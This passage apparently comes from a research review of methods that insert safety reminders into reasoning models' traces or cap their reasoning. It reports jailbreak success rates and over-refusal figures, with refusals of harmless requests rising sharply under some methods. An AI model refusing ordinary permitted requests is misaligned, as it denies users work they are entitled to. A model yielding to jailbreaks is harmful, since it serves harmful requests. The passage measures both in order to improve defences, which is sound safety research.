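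| QwQ-32B | 93% | 99% | 78.5% | 98.5% |
| AM-Thinking-v1 (32B) | 88% | 91% | 78.5% | 84.5% |

The gains were largest in the weakly aligned distilled models. AM-Thinking-v1 gained little, and its share of safe answers to the harmful requests in a third set, XSTest, fell from 88.5% to 85%. The reminder's list of harms closely matches the categories that Llama Guard 3 uses, which may inflate the scores. But refusals also rose when the team counted them by matching stock phrases, from 52% to 82% for the 7B model on JailbreakBench.

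On the other two benchmarks, which measure reasoning, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 86.2% in mathematics and from 39.9% to 37.4% in science. Over-refusal rose much more, from 4.4% to 19.2% on the harmless requests in XSTest. The phrase list includes words such as "illegal", so some responses counted as refusals may have been helpful answers that mentioned the law.

The same passage also worked at fixed positions. The share of safe answers on JailbreakBench was 86% with the passage in the prompt, 100% with it always in the trace, and 99% with it in the answer. The wording alone accounts for most of the improvement from 53%, and a later position adds another 13 to 14 points. This additional gain could come from the shorter distance to the answer, or from the model continuing the inserted text as if it were its own reasoning. Always inserting the passage in the trace cut mathematics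 accuracy to 79.6% and raised over-refusal to 31.6%, so there is a practical benefit to inserting it selectively.

It is less clear that low entropy identifies the right moment to insert the passage. When the team reversed the rule and inserted it only where entropy was above 1.0, 86% of answers were safe and over-refusal was 18.4%, close to the 90% and 19.2% under the original rule. The other thresholds also mostly traded safety against over-refusal. Inserting the passage at random points for comparison would show whether the entropy signal helps.

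When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, 68% of its answers were safe, a much lower share than with the fixed passage. If reminders worked mainly by drawing attention back to the request, the tailored ones should have done at least as well. Kim and colleagues found that the tailored reminders were often ambiguous in tone, apparently because the harmful request had influenced them.

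### Interruptions without a safety message

SafeRemind's tests don't include a neutral passage of equal length, which would show whether interrupting the model with any text helps. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this control. Its method, SafeThink, is for models that reason about images and text. A guardrail scores each reasoning step, and if a step is unsafe, the system discards it and inserts "Wait, think safely" before the model tries again.

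While choosing the phrase "Wait, think safely", the team also tested "Wait, think again", which has the same number of words. The next reasoning steps rose above the safety threshold after "think safely" but stayed below it after "think again". Both phrases interrupt the model and add recent text, so the difference must come from the mention of safety. The comparison measured the safety of reasoning steps, not refusals.

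SafeThink sharply reduced successful attacks even when it could act only in the first one to three steps. The model has written little text after the request by then, so dilution can hardly be the problem, and early commitment is a better explanation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested unrelated sentences in *ReasoningGuard*. Their system inserts a safety reminder where the trace moves from restating the request to working on it, then samples several continuations and keeps the one that attends most to the reminder. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 2.60 with no insertion and 1.00 with the safety reminder. They averaged 2.56 with a remark about the weather, 2.60 with a nonsense word and 1.78 with a sentence about a good restaurant. An unrelated interruption can apparently help sometimes, though much less than a safety reminder. The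 unrelated sentences were shorter than the reminder, so this was not an equal-length control either.

The effect of Wang and colleagues' method on refusals of harmless requests varies by model. Outright refusals rose from 0% to 8% in the Llama distillation and from 2% to 36% in the 7B Qwen one, although Wang and colleagues say that the method avoids excessive caution. Ghosal and colleagues checked accuracy on visual mathematics problems, which doesn't measure over-refusal of sensitive but harmless requests.

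The success of these reminders shows that models can still refuse partway through a harmful trace, but it doesn't show why they would otherwise have complied. A reminder could compensate for diluted attention, interrupt an early commitment to comply, or counteract the late suppression of refusal that Yin and colleagues found.

### Capping the trace

If long reasoning weakens refusal, a developer could limit it. Ghosal and colleagues compared SafeThink with two such limits from Jiang and colleagues, an empty trace and a fixed one-line trace, and with a safety sentence at the start of an otherwise normal trace. These are averages over several image-and-text models:

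| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy, visual mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Empty trace | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| One-line trace | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Safety sentence at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points and still left nearly a third of attacks successful. The drop in successful attacks may be partly an artefact, because the scoring covered the trace and answer together, as in the original tests of these limits. The safety sentence reduced successful attacks about as much and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

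The loss of ability also depends on how the cap works. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared models that skip the trace with models that must stop reasoning and answer when they reach a token limit. For the same total tokens, skipping the trace gave better accuracy. A model without a trace can still work through a problem in its written solution, whereas a cutoff may leave the reasoning unfinished. A developer who needs short outputs may therefore lose less accuracy by turning reasoning off than by cutting it short.

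Less reasoning does not always make a model safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models of different sizes. Reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest models but reduced it in the mid-sized ones. A cap on reasoning could do the most damage when a model has to infer a harmful aim from a long input, since GPT-OSS-120B gave far more safe responses to such requests at higher reasoning effort. Ri and colleagues also found that turning reasoning off mostly trades one kind of error for the other, so a cap needs to be tested for over-refusal as much as a reminder does.

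A cap is also a poor test of dilution because it both shortens the context and removes the plans, justifications and safety checks that the model would have written.

### Reminders and summaries in long sessions

In long inputs, moving an instruction may make the response safer, even without an added cue to refuse. Lu and colleagues describe cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B followed a harmful instruction placed before a long document but responded safely when the same instruction came after it. Position made the difference in these cases, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

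Coding agents have a similar problem with ordinary instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told in its system prompt to run tests after every edit but stops as the session grows. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens, so the agent's software inserts short reminders when particular events occur and uses counters to limit how often. The reminders are added as user messages so that they appear near the end of the conversation. The paper describes the agent as measurably better with reminders, but this concerns reliability at programming tasks, not refusal.

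*Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026) argues that periodically repeating a system prompt has little theoretical basis and uses many tokens when the prompt is long. It proposes storing safety instructions in a form that lets a system recover them accurately from a corrupted copy. This would preserve the instructions, but a model can still fail to follow an intact instruction in its context.

Summarizing earlier text would shorten it while keeping some of its content. In one condition of *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), GPT-4o summarizes a model's trace and the model answers from the summary. This method could help separate the effects of length and content on refusal if the summary preserved every judgement about the request and added none. In a long conversation, the summary would also have to keep small signs of a user's intent.
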